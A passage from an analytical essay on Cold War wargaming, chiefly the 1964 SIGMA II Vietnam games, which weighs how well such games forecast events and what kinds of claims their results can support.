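The games had little effect beforehand. George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked his superior, Dean Rusk, why they were contemplating air attacks when a recent game had shown them to be ineffective. In October 1964 he sent a long memorandum to Rusk, Bundy and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense. The Office of the Historian's *370. Editorial Note* lists the memorandum's four options: carrying on as before, taking over the war, an air offensive against the North and a political settlement. Ball remembered that Rusk and Bundy dismissed the memorandum as a diversion from the question of how to win. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the games' results got past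 McNamara to President Johnson. They also write that the games reduced the confidence of John McCone, the CIA's director, in strategic bombing. But Ford reports that McCone still held in late 1964 and early 1965 that any bombing should be sudden and large.

McNamara objected that the games gave too much weight to human emotions and too little to rational calculations of damage. RAND's divisions had quarrelled over much the same thing. In Vietnam the game was more accurate than the calculations, but one success is weak evidence that games are the better method.

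Analysts had reached the same conclusion without a game. In February and March 1964, a small group under Robert Johnson of the State Department studied whether bombing would work. In its report of 19 March, the group predicted that the North would persevere and escalate in return. The game began eighteen days later, and intelligence officers were well represented on its teams, so it was not an independent check on the report. A free-form game also depends on its referees' judgement of how well a country stands up to bombing. LeMay was therefore right that the organisers could have decided the result, although there is no evidence that they did so dishonestly. Two CIA players made the opposite complaint, writing that the participants had assumed too easily that attacks on the North would stop the war in the South, and had badly underestimated public opinion.

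The war also tested only one kind of bombing, because LeMay wanted a short, overwhelming campaign and the United States escalated gradually. The failure of that policy supports the game's warning about gradual pressure but doesn't show what LeMay's plan would have done. Whether the bombing succeeded also depends on the standard used. Biles, in *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam*, judged the campaign by the policymakers' goals, while the players of 1964 had mostly asked whether it would save the South.

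Some of SIGMA II's forecasts were wrong. The game ended with the United States planning landings in North Vietnam and air attacks on China, and with its troops facing a Chinese division in Laos, but the real war did not become a war with China. Another forecast was nearly right. In the game, the president sent a Marine force to Vietnam on 26 February 1965, and Johnson actually sent one on 8 March. But that event seems to come from the opening scenario, which ran up to 12 April, so the designers foresaw it before play began. A good scenario can be accurate without being played. Brewer praised one that Harvey DeWeerd, a veteran of RAND's games, wrote in 1968 about the next five years in the Middle East, because so much of it came true.

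One correct answer from a crisis game is weak evidence that such games are informative. Suppose we think they are equally likely to be informative (right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions) or useless (right on half). One correct answer raises the probability that they are informative from 50 to 62 percent, and five independent correct answers would raise it to 91 percent. The SIGMA games count as fewer than five independent answers, because the same organisation staged them repeatedly on one subject, and by 1966 the players already knew how the bombing was going.

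People also remember the games that matched later events. If ten games each had a one-in-five chance of matching events by luck, there would be an 89 percent chance that at least one did. To test the games fairly, researchers would have to take every crisis game from a given period, write down what each one implied before looking at events, and count the misses as well as the hits. Brewer asked for a similar comparison in 1974.

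The most useful part of a game can be a question that nobody follows up. When Japanese naval staff played through their plan before the Battle of Midway in 1942, somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet while it was attacking the island. The planners neither answered nor searched the area more thoroughly, and the Americans did ambush the fleet. Rubel considers the planners' inaction the real failure. He defends the umpires, whom historians often mock for reviving a sunken carrier, because an improbable dice roll had sunk it.

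### Matching results to uses

The evidence that a result needs depends on what people want to do with it.

| Claim | What would support it | What RAND had in the 1950s and 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| This outcome follows from these payoffs | A correct proof | Solved zero-sum models |
| Players can overlook this problem or misread this signal | One game in which they do | The NATO players' doubts about their own defence plans |
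| This feature makes nuclear use more likely | Many games that differ only in that feature | Nothing |
| Governments would use nuclear weapons this often | Forecasts checked against many real crises | Nothing |

The mathematicians' game can therefore support a warning that two rivals who think only about each other may let a third win. The social scientists' game can support a list of political problems for officials to study further, such as the conditions for sharing nuclear weapons within NATO. Neither game can support an estimate of how likely a nuclear war was. A language-model player can help find a badly worded rule or an overlooked move, but how often it makes a particular choice is evidence only about the model.

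It is best to agree on the permitted uses of a game's result before play begins, when nobody knows whose plan it will embarrass. Downes-Martin and colleagues list three conditions present in nearly all scientific fraud: people think they already know the answer, their careers are under pressure, and nobody expects a repeat of the work to give exactly the same result. All three occur in wargaming. They advise sponsors to let an independent board review the game, and to play Red rather than play Blue or referee. In SIGMA II, Bundy and LeMay were both on the Blue side.
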